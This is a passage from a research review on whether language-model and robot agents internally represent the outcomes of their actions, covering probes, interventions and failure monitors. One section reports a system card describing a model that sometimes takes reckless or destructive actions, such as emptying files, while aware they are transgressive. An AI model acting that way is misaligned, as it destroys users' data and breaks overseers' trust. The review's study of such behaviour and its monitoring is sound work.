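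How easy these predictions are to read depends on whether the agent uses them to choose actions or only in training. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) describes a type of system in which a world model predicts the result of each candidate action, a second model scores the predictions, and the system takes the action with the best score. These written counterfactual predictions affect the choice by design. Many other methods use predictions only to train the agent.

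*Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, by Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), is an example of the latter. During reinforcement learning, the same language model learns to choose actions and to predict the text that the environment returns. Its training loss is

*L* = *L*_action + *λ* · *L*_prediction,

where *λ* shrinks as the agent's average reward approaches the maximum. After training, the agent just chooses actions and writes no predictions.

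The predicted text comes after the action, and later text cannot influence earlier computation. The model can therefore meet the prediction objective by working out the consequence only after it has written the action. An experimenter could easily obtain counterfactual predictions by appending any action and asking the model to continue, but the model might not have computed those predictions when it made its choice. Lu and colleagues did not probe for them.

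They did test whether correct predictions matter for performance. On ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, a small model solved 70.0% of tasks after ordinary reinforcement learning and 77.9% with the prediction objective. When they shuffled the training data so that actions no longer matched their results, it solved 72.2%.

Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* They rewarded a larger model only for predicting the next observation. In one control, they used observations from unrelated moments as the targets, and in another they replaced the reward with a coin flip.

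| Training on ALFWorld | Correct predictions | Tasks solved per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 11% |
| True next observation | 57% | 37% |
| Mismatched observation | 27% | 35% |
| Coin-flip reward | 53% | 30% |

Training on mismatched targets kept nearly nine-tenths of the improvement, compared with just over a quarter in Lu and colleagues' experiment. The different starting points probably explain much of this gap. Che and colleagues started from a model that failed to carry out a valid action on 63% of its steps, and all three kinds of training cut that to below 20%. Lu and colleagues measured the gain over an agent that had already learned from task reward, so generic training had less left to fix.

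Che and colleagues also compared models at 710 fixed decision points. The model trained on true observations favoured the correct next observation far more strongly than the model trained on mismatched ones, yet the two chose similar actions after reasoning. *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (2026) likewise argues that accurate predictions and good decisions are different goals, and proposes training on what the agent reports being unsure about.

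### When the prediction is in writing

In *Dyna-Think*, Yu, Peng and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write down what an action would do before taking it. The model operates a computer and predicts, for example, whether a command will copy a file into a folder. It first learned to imitate the reasoning of a larger model, DeepSeek-R1, of which they kept only the reasoning behind the action and the simulation of its effects. One version then learned from critiques of its predictions, such as a reminder that the folder might not exist.

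Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o extract each written prediction and compare it with the next state of the computer. After imitation, 38.9% of predictions were correct. Further training on successful runs raised this to 46.6%, and adding the critiques raised it to 55.7%. The share of tasks solved rose from 22.6% to 23.2% and then to 26.6%. Within each version, the agent was more likely to solve tasks where its predictions were more accurate, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.45. Task difficulty alone could produce these correlations, since the outcomes of easier tasks are also easier to predict.

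A written prediction can be read without a probe, but it may not drive the action. Che and colleagues describe a case where a model holding an apple writes that heating it in the microwave won't work because the apple isn't inside. The model decides to try anyway and succeeds. Someone who read only the written prediction would have expected a different action.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, examined when a model settles on an action. They had gpt-oss-20b, an open language model, find a key and unlock a door in a small grid world. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and forced it to choose a direction. Its preferred direction typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. In 753 decisions the model also stated its choice explicitly, and its preference had almost always settled before that statement, by a median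 of 523 tokens. A prediction written after the preference settles but before the model states its choice may justify a choice already made.

The written reasoning still matters. When Okcu and colleagues transplanted the beginning of the reasoning from one decision into another, the forced choice followed the transplanted text. Editing activations during the reasoning had much less effect, even though probes could decode state information from those activations. In three failures they describe, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked when asked directly about its surroundings, but moved that way anyway. They asked in separate runs, so the model may have worked out that the way was blocked only in response to the question.

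Okcu and colleagues compared reports and probes for the present state, but not for predicted outcomes. An agent like Dyna-Think would make that second comparison possible. Just before the agent writes its prediction about a file copy, one could probe for whether the copy will fail, then find cases where the probe and the text disagree. Changing only the predicted result in the text would then show whether the agent's next action depends on the written prediction.

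## Do language-model agents represent what their actions will do?

Most language-model agents act without writing down what they expect the action to do, so any forecast has to be in their activations. Suppose a user asks an agent to free up disk space, and it is about to delete a folder called "results". Its activations might encode the folder's name, which it is about to write, or a command it plans to run afterwards, such as a check of the free space. They might also encode that the deletion will destroy the only copy of some measurements. Only the loss of the measurements is a predicted outcome, and researchers have the least evidence that agents represent this kind of content.

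### The model's own coming text

A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, but its activations also contain information about later ones. *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to read later tokens from the activations at a single position. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, looked instead for properties of the whole response. They recorded a model's activations before it wrote its first word and trained small non-linear probes to predict six things:

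- how long the response would be
- how many steps a solution to a maths problem would take
- which animal would appear in a story
- which option the model would choose after explaining its reasons
- whether its answer would be correct
- whether it would agree with true statements and reject false ones

In models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the probes did better than chance on all six properties, even on prompts from a dataset they had not seen in training. But when Dong and colleagues asked the models themselves to estimate one of these properties, the length of their answers, the estimates had little or no correlation with the actual lengths.

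Some of this information could come from the prompt alone, since a hard problem needs many steps whoever solves it. Dong and colleagues point out that the probes for length and number of steps did poorly on early layers and best on middle ones, so the network must do some computation before the probes can read these properties. But a network that only recognises how hard a problem is would show the same pattern. Dong and colleagues leave open whether the model uses any of this information when it writes.

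The evidence for planned rhymes is stronger because it includes interventions. In a 2025 study published on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, Lindsey and colleagues at the company examined Claude 3.5 Haiku using a trained approximation of the model that splits its computation into 30 million features, similar to the tool Lin and colleagues later applied to a chess network. They report that the model continued one prompt, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

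Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed these features and injected one for "green", the last word changed, but only if they intervened at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting "rabbit" or "green" made the model end its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. The rest of the line changed to suit the new ending. After a first line about moonlight, for example, the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

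This effect on the earlier words matters because *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* counts something as latent planning only if one representation helps to cause both the planned word and the words that prepare for it. The evidence from other models is mixed by that standard. Hanna and Ameisen found that changing the rhyme features in Qwen3 models with 8 to 14 billion parameters changed the rhyme. But when they kept the altered beginning of the line and stopped intervening, the models returned to the original rhyme about 60% of the time, so the altered beginning had not committed the line to the new rhyme.

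Where a model stores the rhyme also varies. In Gemma 3 27B, Ma and Rui found that control over the rhyme moves from the last word of the first line to the line break at around layer 30. They traced about 90% of this transfer to five attention heads. In *What's the plan?* (2026), intervening on the last word of the first line could change the planned rhyme in every model tested, but intervening on the line break could change it in only some.

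Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, found no plan at the line break in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. When he injected a word's feature there, the word became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme stayed the same. Replacing all the activations at the line break with those from a poem with a different rhyme changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Jacopin regards this as a limit on where Lindsey and colleagues' finding in Claude 3.5 Haiku applies rather than a refutation, since that model is far larger and he had to find his features by a different method. Lindsey and colleagues themselves found planned words in only about half of their poems.

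A planned rhyme is a planned action, like the rook move that Leela represents before making it. The model completes the plan just by writing "rabbit". When an agent types a command, however, the computer determines what follows. If an agent types the same deletion command on two machines and only one has a backup, the planned text is identical but the effects differ. A probe that reads the planned text would give the same output for both. Most of Dong and colleagues' targets are likewise properties of the response. Whether an answer is correct also depends on a fact about the world, but answering doesn't change that fact.

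Language models are trained to some extent to predict the effects of actions, because their training text includes recorded computer sessions in which the computer's output follows the command. But like the agents trained to predict the next observation, a model may predict the output only after it has written the command.

### Planned moves on a grid

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b navigate to a goal in gridworlds of 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares. The model received the whole grid as text and reasoned before choosing each move. The researchers recorded its activations at the end of the prompt, before it began to reason, and just before it gave its first move. They then trained a decoder on these activations from 3,000 runs to predict the next ten moves.

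The best decoder predicted the next move correctly 66% of the time from activations after reasoning, compared with 41.5% from activations before reasoning. For sequences of five moves or more, activations from before reasoning worked better. A sequence counted as correct only if every move was right, so random guessing among the four directions succeeds with probability 0.25^*N* for *N* moves. The decoder got 7.3% of five-move sequences right, about 75 times chance.

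Arghal and colleagues guarded against the decoder working out the route itself in two ways. They made it predict all ten moves at once, so it could not base later moves on its own predictions of earlier ones. They also compared decoders with one, two and four layers, since more layers should consistently help if the decoder were working out the route. Instead, the two-layer decoder did better than the four-layer one after reasoning, and even the one-layer decoder could read the next move about half the time.

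This makes it less likely that the decoder does all the planning, but it is not conclusive. With only 3,000 training runs, the largest decoder may have overfitted. The one-layer decoder's accuracy also dropped quickly on longer sequences. The second layer might be decoding a plan stored in a complicated form, or doing some of the planning.

Random guessing is also a weak baseline, because an agent that has just moved right is likely to move right again. Suppose a decoder reads only the first move, with the same 41.5% accuracy, and predicts that the agent will keep going in that direction. If the agent goes straight on with a probability of 65% at each step, the decoder's expected scores are close to the reported ones:

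| Moves that must all be correct | Decoder before reasoning | Random guessing | First move, then straight on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.5% | 25% | 41.5% |
| 5 | 7.3% | 0.1% | 7.4% |
| 6 | 5.0% | 0.02% | 4.8% |
| 7 | 3.8% | 0.006% | 3.1% |

The 65% is invented, and the true figure depends on the grids. But the comparison shows that a score far above 0.25^*N* can occur without a stored sequence of moves. A better test would use routes with turns, especially ones where a wall forces the agent to move away from the goal first.

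The decoder could also use the present state. A separate non-linear probe located the agent and the goal to within two squares on average, even on the largest grids, although it was poor at finding walls. A decoder could predict the general direction of travel from these approximate positions without using any plan.

Arghal and colleagues also used the decoded maps to examine the agent's mistakes. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been correct on the decoded map. This test resembles checking whether a probe is wrong when the agent is wrong, and the result is some evidence that the map reflects what the agent believed. However, two of the four directions often lead towards the goal on an open grid, so many of the mistakes would be correct even on a map with the goal in a random place.

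Patching in activations from grids where the agent or the goal was in a different place mostly failed to change the model's choice of move. It worked only when it covered every layer at once, either at the tokens for the grid or just before the answer. Patching a single layer at the positions where the probes had worked had no effect. The decoded plans may therefore play little part in choosing the move, or the model may keep the same information in several places.

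Even a perfect decoder of an agent's moves would not show whether the agent represents their outcome, because its position after five moves can be worked out from its present position and the moves. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) chose a target that depends on where each move leads. They used a linear probe to estimate how far the agent would be from the goal after a move in each of the four directions on a 5 × 5 grid, going around any walls it had already seen. In three language models, the probe picked the best direction in about 98% or more of the test positions. It also worked where a detour was necessary and a simple rule that ignores walls gave the wrong answer.

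The probe covers moves the agent does not make, so its target is counterfactual. But that target is distance to the goal, which is a value or close to one. Many different positions have the same distance, so the distance does not describe the state of the world after the move.

### Changes in a robot's surroundings

The effects of a robot's actions are harder to deduce from the action alone. OpenVLA, a robot controller with 7 billion parameters, receives a camera image and a written instruction and outputs a movement of a robot arm. It learned by imitating recorded demonstrations, which never required it to predict the next image. In *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025) asked whether its activations nevertheless contain information about how the scene will change.

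Their target is a difference between embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the input before the main layers process it. Molinari and colleagues averaged it over the whole image. If *e_t* is the average embedding at time *t*, the probe has to predict

Δ*e* = *e*_(*t*+*K*) − *e_t*,

where *K* is 1, 3, 10 or 30 time steps. The subtraction stops the probe from scoring well just by copying the present embedding.

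They used 400 episodes from four sets of simulated tasks in the LIBERO benchmark, nearly 67,000 steps in all, and trained linear and non-linear probes at four layers. The score is *R*², the share of the variation in the target that the probe explains. An *R*² of 0 means the probe does no better than always predicting the average change, and 1 means its predictions are perfect.

| Steps ahead (*K*) | Test *R*² of the best probe, across the four task sets |
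|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09–0.18 |
| 3 | 0.16–0.32 |
| 10 | 0.33–0.55 |
| 30 | 0.52–0.67 |

Changes over thirty steps are easier to predict than changes over one. Molinari and colleagues explain that noise dominates over a single step, while a consistent change builds up over more steps. The scores fall again beyond about a hundred steps.

As a baseline, they trained the same kinds of probe on the current embedding alone. The best probe with access to the activations beat the best baseline probe on every task set and at every *K*. In an early version of OpenVLA, the baseline sometimes won, so the advantage seems to develop during training. Probes trained on shuffled targets predicted nothing. Linear probes usually did better than non-linear ones, and the middle layers were the most informative.

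Molinari and colleagues conclude that OpenVLA has an internal world model. The coming change is easier to read from the network's layers than from the baseline probe's input, which is only the present scene. But much of the one-step score might come from combining the arm's position with its next movement, which some of the activations must encode because the network outputs it. A fairer baseline would receive the movement as well.

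One movement does not determine where the arm will be thirty steps later, so the thirty-step scores need another explanation. One possible explanation is that robot tasks follow routines. An arm that has closed its gripper on a mug will probably lift the mug and carry it somewhere. If a probe can decode the task's current stage from the activations, it can learn from its training episodes what usually happens next. Its predictions would then come from the routine, even if OpenVLA computed only its next movement.

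Averaging over the image is also a problem, because the target then mixes changes in the arm with changes in the objects around it. The arm's future position depends mostly on the planned actions, while whether the mug moves with it is an outcome of those actions. A probe could reach a fairly high *R*² by predicting the arm and ignoring the mug.

An experimenter could separate the two by having the arm pull in the same way on a drawer whose latch is open in one scene and closed in the other. A probe that detects only the movement would predict the same change in both scenes. The probe would also have to beat the fairer baseline, because the latch is visible in the image.

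Molinari and colleagues describe their comparison with embeddings as a way to establish a causal link, but they did not intervene on OpenVLA's activations, so the results don't show whether the model uses the information to choose its movements. Molinari and colleagues also sketch a safety system that would break the predicted change into recognisable parts, such as a mug leaving the table, so that an operator could veto the action. They have not trained the component that would identify these parts.

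### Features for an action's effects

A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to express activations as a combination of a few features chosen from thousands. Researchers usually label a feature after looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly. This could help them find representations of predicted outcomes without deciding in advance which outcomes to look for. For example, they might find a feature that means "this will destroy data" without having searched for it.

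Few reports describe features that represent what an agent's actions will do. Most of the related examples from 2025 and 2026 concern something else, such as a word the model is about to write or the kind of action it is taking. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder with 2,048 features on 500 runs of a robot controller, but looked for patterns related to whether a run succeeded or failed, not to the effect of a particular movement.

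The closest examples come from system cards, the reports developers publish on how they tested a model. Anthropic's 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions while pursuing a user's goals. According to the card, interpretability analyses indicate that the model is aware, while acting, that these actions are transgressive.

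Anthropic's earlier card for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on internal representations that mediate destructive actions. *White-Box Interpretability*, an independent summary of that card, describes how Anthropic searched records of the model's training for unusually strong activations of particular features. One feature, labeled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing", was active on words such as "dishonest" while the model proposed emptying some files instead of deleting them.

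The summary also reports that features for transgressive actions made the model more likely to carry out the action at moderate strength, but led it to refuse at high strength. These features therefore seem to affect behaviour, but a monitor that only detected one of them would not show which effect it was having.

However, they encode the kind of action rather than its consequences. A model can represent that emptying a file breaks a rule without representing what data will be lost, and it can predict that loss without treating the deletion as wrong, for example when the user has asked for it.

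A feature labelled "data loss" would need careful testing too. It might respond to lost data as a topic, or to any command that deletes something. Take the agent that is about to delete "results", and suppose its earlier file listing shows whether a backup exists. An experimenter could vary both the backup and the command. A feature for the predicted loss should be active in only one of the four cases:

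| | Backup exists | No backup |
|---|---|---|
| Agent is about to list the folder's contents | Inactive | Inactive |
| Agent is about to delete the folder | Inactive | Active |

A feature for the present state would be active whenever there is no backup, even if the agent isn't about to delete anything, and a feature for the next action would be active whenever that action is a deletion, with or without a backup. If a single feature is active only when the agent is about to delete something that has no backup, the network has already combined the state and the action, so the probe doesn't have to. Timing would matter too, because a feature that becomes active only after the agent has typed the command cannot have influenced the decision to type it.

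If the feature is active before the agent decides whether to delete the data, the experimenter could suppress it. In an agent that normally protects data, suppressing the feature should make deletion more likely when there is no backup and have little effect when there is one.

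## Can an agent's coming success or failure be read before it happens?

In software engineering, researchers can easily label the results of an agent's actions by running the program's tests after every change. In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) used these labels to look for predicted outcomes in agents that repair software.

Two open models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, attempted 1,231 tasks from the benchmarks SWE-Bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. Each model tried each task up to ten times, for a total of 22,714 runs. The median run has 52 steps, where a step is one response from the model and the output of the command it ran.

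After each edit, Silva and colleagues saved the program and checked four of its properties. They then trained linear probes to read these properties of the current program from the model's activations. The table gives the AUROC at the best layer.

| Property of the current program | Laguna, Verified | Laguna, Pro | Qwen3.6, Verified | Qwen3.6, Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It parses or compiles | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
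| It passes the benchmark's tests | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| It fails fewer tests than at the start | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| It fails a test that it passed at the start | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

Passing the tests is not quite the same as being correct, but whether a program passes is a fact about it that the agent often has to work out. The probes for passing also worked on the benchmark held out from their training, with an AUROC of about 0.65 to 0.78.

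The first row is less convincing because the probe for Laguna on SWE-Bench Pro already scores 0.76 after the network's first layer, and its score drops to nearly chance on the other benchmark. SWE-Bench Pro contains several programming languages. If code in some of them fails to compile more often, the probe may mostly be detecting the language.

### Twenty-five steps ahead

To measure how far ahead the activations are predictive, Silva and colleagues trained a separate probe for each horizon *k* from 0 to 50. Each probe takes the activations at one step and predicts a property of the program *k* steps later. They call the range of *k* over which these predictions work the agent's latent programming horizon.

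For Laguna on SWE-Bench Verified, the AUROC for passing the tests falls from about 0.77 at *k* = 0 to 0.55 at *k* = 25. On SWE-Bench Pro, it falls from 0.82 to 0.65. The curves then level off at about 0.52 and 0.60, respectively, up to *k* = 50. Silva and colleagues conclude that the agents anticipate the results of their edits up to roughly 25 steps ahead, and compare this to look-ahead in chess and Sokoban networks.

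The labels allow a simpler explanation. A label changes only when the agent edits the program. Every later step keeps that label until the next edit, and steps before the first edit have the label of the original program. The median run contains only two edits, so the program is often the same many steps later. Suppose an agent takes 80 steps and edits the program at steps 20 and 40:

| Step the activations come from | Horizon *k* | Step the label comes from | Program that determines the label |
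|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 15 | The original program |
| 22 | 10 | 32 | The first edit, which the agent has already made |
| 22 | 25 | 47 | The second edit, which the agent has yet to make |

Only the last row requires predicting a future edit. In the other two rows, a probe can give the right answer by reading the present program. The published curves combine all three cases.

A probe may score well without detecting whether the current program is any good. By definition, a program can't fail fewer tests than at the start until the agent has edited it. Suppose 40% of the activations come from before the first edit, 30% from after an edit that helped (the positive cases), and 30% from after one that didn't. A probe that detects only whether the agent has edited anything gives the same high score to every activation after an edit. Across all pairs of one positive and one negative case, it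 ranks the positive case higher in 4/7 and ties in the other 3/7, for an AUROC of 0.79. The percentages are invented, but they show how high a score this cue alone could produce.

The task's difficulty is another cue. An easy task is more likely than a hard one to have a working program 50 steps from now, so a probe that recognises easy tasks will do better than chance at any horizon. Together, these cues could produce the observed curve, a steep fall followed by a plateau above chance. The probe would do worse at longer horizons as the agent replaces the present program, but it would stay above chance because the task's difficulty still helps predict the outcome.

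Silva and colleagues' controls do not exclude either explanation. They shuffled the labels, which brought the AUROC down to 0.50, and kept all runs of a task on the same side of the train/test split. A probe could still be using information about the present program or about how hard a new task looks. Because the original analysis used only runs of more than 50 steps, they repeated it for horizons up to 15 and got a curve of the same shape. This tests whether the selection of runs affected the result, but it doesn't show what information the probes use.

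### Twenty runs of two Django tasks

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* uses two repair tasks from the web framework Django to illustrate how much difficulty alone can contribute to predicting success or failure. One agent attempted each task ten times, solving the first in nine runs and the second in one.

Suppose a score for predicting failure is simply the task's failure rate, so that every run of the first task gets 0.1 and every run of the second gets 0.9. The score contains nothing about any particular run. There are ten failed and ten successful runs, which make 100 pairs of one failed and one successful run:

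| Failed run | Successful run | Pairs | Which run gets the higher score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second task | First task | 81 | The failed run, correctly |
| First task | First task | 9 | Neither |
| Second task | Second task | 9 | Neither |
| First task | Second task | 1 | The successful run, wrongly |

A tie counts as half, so the pooled AUROC is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90. Within either task, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.50. The score perfectly separates the harder task from the easier one, but it can't be used to predict which runs within a task will fail.

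In general, a pooled AUROC is a weighted average:

*A*_pooled = *w* · *A*_within + (1 − *w*) · *A*_cross

Here *w* is the fraction of pairs in which both runs are attempts at the same task by the same model. *A*_within is the AUROC on those pairs, and *A*_cross is the AUROC on the rest. In the Django example, *w* is 0.18, *A*_within is 0.5 and *A*_cross is 81/82.

The weight *w* shrinks as the number of tasks grows. For Laguna's runs on the 500 tasks of SWE-Bench Verified, it is about 0.0007. If a monitor improved from guessing at random to perfectly separating each task's successful and failed runs, its pooled AUROC would rise by only about 0.0003. Pooled AUROC therefore can't show whether a monitor recognises a failing run. On another collection of 80,036 coding runs, scoring each run only by how often the same model's other attempts at the task failed gave a pooled AUROC of 0.945.

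### The first ten turns

The same study then reused Silva and colleagues' runs on SWE-Bench Verified, which include ten attempts per task and model, enough to compare successful and failed runs directly. The researchers took activations after the model's first, third, fifth and tenth turns, and trained linear probes to predict whether the run would fail.

The average within-task AUROC was 0.509 for Qwen3.6 and 0.513 for Laguna. After correction for the number of tests, only one combination of turn and layer differed significantly from chance, with an AUROC of 0.551 for Qwen3.6. The probes could detect other information in the activations, including which software project the agent was working on and how long the run had become. A baseline using only three measures of length had a higher pooled AUROC than the Laguna probes at all four turns, but its within-task AUROC was also about 0.50.

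The experiment could have missed a weak signal. Laguna had 142 usable tasks with both successes and failures, which gave a standard error of 0.0193 for the within-task AUROC. At the usual 5% significance level, the true AUROC would have to be about 2.8 standard errors above chance, or 0.5 + 2.8 × 0.0193 = 0.554, for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A strong early signal is therefore unlikely in this setting, but an AUROC of 0.53 is still possible.

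The probes were also trained on all tasks together. Nearly all the differences they could use in training were between tasks, so they may have learned to predict task difficulty and missed a fainter pattern that separates runs of the same task. Training directly on pairs of runs of the same task brought only a modest improvement. On the larger collection, a predictor trained this way, using features of the visible record instead of activations, reached 0.526 after one turn and 0.547 after five.

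These results weaken the case for a long programming horizon but do not refute it. They concern whether the success of the whole run can be read from its first ten turns. Silva and colleagues ask about the program's state at a given step, which may result from one particular edit. At turn 30, an agent might correctly expect its next edit to break a test, even if nothing at turn 10 determined how the run would end.

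Silva and colleagues' public dataset would allow a more direct test. Across runs of the same task, one could select moments when the program fails its tests and the agent is about to make an edit, then compare edits that fix the program with edits that don't. The present label would be the same in every case. The activations would have to come from before the agent writes the edit, because afterwards a probe could judge the edit from its text.

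### Four tokens into a reasoning trace

Researchers have made similar claims about models that write out their reasoning before answering. Several groups report that probes can predict whether the answer will be correct with an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.95, in one case from the first four tokens. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) closely reconstructed the four-token case using public data, with 256 attempts by a 7-billion-parameter model at each of 128 maths problems.

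After four tokens, the probe's pooled AUROC was 0.849, close to the 0.84 in the original. Bulut then tested the same probe separately on each of the 22 problems that had enough successes and failures. Its average AUROC fell to 0.496, and it was indistinguishable from chance at all ten points tested, from token 4 to token 512.

Even the pooled AUROC dropped to about 0.55 by token 32, whereas a probe that detected how an attempt was going should improve as the attempt progressed. Bulut suggests instead that the first activations still contain information about the prompt, which the probe can use to predict the problem's difficulty, and that this information fades as the model writes.

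Predicting success from a problem's difficulty alone is enough to match many of the published scores. On 192,315 answers by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, Bulut predicted whether each answer was correct from how often the model's other answers to the same problem were correct. This gave an AUROC of 0.873 without using the reasoning or the question, although most problems had only one other answer.

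To look for a signal that a probe trained on all problems might miss, Bulut also subtracted each problem's average activations before training, which removes most of the information about difficulty. This probe was still at chance after four tokens, but reached a within-problem AUROC of 0.556 after 32 and stayed between 0.52 and 0.54 after that. The activations therefore contain some information about the individual attempt, though on average not much.

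Probes fitted to a single problem did well on three of the 22 problems, with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.92 after four tokens. In two of these, the failed attempts were only a sixth to a quarter as long as the successful ones, because the model sometimes answered without reasoning. The probes for these two could have been detecting, from the first few words, that the model was about to skip the reasoning, which is closer to a planned action than to an expectation of failure. The three problems account for only 84 of the 2,178 failures.

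### Outcomes that are still open

A within-task AUROC near 0.5 may also mean that the outcome is not yet settled. Before the model writes its first token, every attempt at a task has the same input and therefore the same activations, so no probe can tell the attempts apart. They become distinguishable only as the model's random sampling makes them diverge.

Suppose that after ten turns, half the attempts at a task have a 60% chance of success and the other half have a 40% chance. Even if the activations encoded these chances perfectly, the within-task AUROC would be only 0.60. The better half would produce 60% of the successful runs and 40% of the failed ones. If each successful run were paired with each failed one, the successful run would have had the higher chance in 36% of pairs and the same chance in 48%. Ties count half, so the AUROC would be 0.36 + 0.24 = 0.60.

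Bulut found many reasoning traces in this open state. In one experiment, two small models continued their own reasoning several times from the same point. At 148 points, some but not all of the first four attempts succeeded, so Bulut ran four more. At 55 of these, between three and five of the eight attempts succeeded. Some of the 55 probably had true success rates further from even than eight attempts could show. But where the odds really are close to even, neither the reasoning so far nor the model's activations at that point can determine whether the model will be right.

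An agent can therefore have an accurate expectation that a within-task test will not detect. If it recognises a hard task and expects to fail most of the time, its prediction is the same for all ten attempts. A pooled AUROC could reflect this prediction of the odds of success, but it could also reflect a representation of the task's difficulty that includes no forecast.

### Stopping a failing run early

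Developers of failure monitors want to recognise early which runs will fail, to save the cost of finishing them. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* tested several published monitors, which use the visible record of a run rather than the agent's activations.

EarlyEval had a pooled AUROC of up to 0.72 before the agent had done anything. Its within-task AUROC at that point had to be exactly 0.50, because runs of the same task don't yet differ. The within-task AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.52 after one step and was still below 0.58 at the end of the run.

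Another monitor, Automata, originally made its predictions at fixed fractions of a run, such as 25%. This leaks the run's final length, which helps to predict failure. If the first quarter of a run contains ten turns, for example, the whole run has about forty. In a reconstruction of Automata, replacing the 25% checkpoint with a fixed number of turns lowered the AUROC from 0.63 to 0.57. Probes of an agent's activations have the same problem if runs are cut at a fraction of their length.

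The signal becomes stronger later in some settings. In coding runs by three Llama models, the within-task AUROC of a predictor based on the visible record rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. The researchers included only runs that lasted at least ten turns, so the rise did not come from short runs dropping out. On Silva and colleagues' runs, similar features were near chance early on but reached 0.656 on complete runs.

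Failures of weaker models are also easier to recognise. After ten turns, the AUROC was 0.636 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.569 for the 405-billion-parameter one. Across 17 models in another collection, it ranged from 0.832 for the weakest to 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. Weak agents may make more obvious mistakes, such as repeating a command that has just failed, although these models also differ in other ways. Either way, the record shows when a failure becomes visible to an observer, but the agent may not have foreseen it.

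The researchers also estimated how accurate a monitor would have to be for stopping runs early to help. They replayed recorded Laguna runs under a fixed token budget and applied simulated monitors of varying quality after five turns. Stopping runs early increased the number of solved tasks only if the monitor's within-task AUROC was at least about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, or 0.93 with 5 million. The actual early monitors they tested reached 0.50 to 0.55.

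Knowing which tasks are easy was much more useful. With 2 million tokens, Qwen3.6 solved 162 tasks when the researchers chose its tasks by estimated difficulty and token use, and 53 when it took them in turn. A probe that detects only difficulty can therefore help decide which tasks to attempt, but not when to stop one.

### Runs of the same task that do separate

Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026), in *Divergent Paths*, found a much stronger signal within individual tasks. They had three models attempt customer-service, function-calling and medical-diagnosis tasks 50 times each, and excluded tasks on which a model always succeeded or always failed. A separate text encoder turned every action and observation into a list of numbers. For each task, they trained simple classifiers on about 33 of the 50 runs and tested them on the rest. The best classifier for each of the nine combinations of model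 and benchmark had an average AUROC between 0.77 and 0.95.

These classifiers used records of complete runs and none of the agent's activations. If a customer-service agent has refunded the wrong order, the record contains the mistake, so a classifier can recognise the failure without predicting it. The result shows that successful and failed runs of a task leave different records, but it does not show that the agent expected to succeed or fail.

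Gill and colleagues then trained a model to judge unfinished runs by comparing them with a few labelled runs of the same task, and let it abstain when unsure. At a strict confidence threshold, it made an early prediction for 45% of the customer-service runs, and 84% of those predictions were right. For function calling, it made a prediction for 37% of runs, and 90% were right. It was close to chance on medical diagnosis. These accuracies are hard to compare with a within-task AUROC, because always predicting failure would be 80% accurate on a task where 80% of runs fail.

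Training on examples from the same task may explain part of the contrast with the early monitors. In customer service, success might depend on whether the agent checks one particular order. A classifier trained on that task can learn which check matters, but a general monitor would need that information in advance. Researchers looking for predicted outcomes in activations could train a separate probe for each task, as Bulut did for maths problems. The text encoder, applied to the same unfinished runs, could serve as the observation baseline.

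### Does the agent know that it needs a tool?

An agent that can use a calculator or a search engine has to decide whether it could answer without one. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* that this can often be read from the agent's activations before it writes anything. They built easy, medium and hard versions of three kinds of task, which test whether the model can do a calculation, knows a fact, or can follow a long procedure without mistakes.

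A task was labeled as needing the tool if the model failed it when forced to answer without tools. A linear probe on the activations at the end of the prompt, trained on 900 tasks and tested on 2,250 others, predicted this label with an AUROC between 0.89 and 0.96 for six models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters.

The target is counterfactual because the models often called a tool instead of answering directly. By default, the smallest model made 864 tool calls on 750 easy tasks, most of which it could have answered without one.

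But each task has a single label for each model, so there are no successful and failed runs of the same task to compare. The model might represent "if I answer this directly, I will get it wrong", or it might represent only that the numbers are large or the name is unfamiliar, in which case the probe could have learned that such questions usually need a tool.

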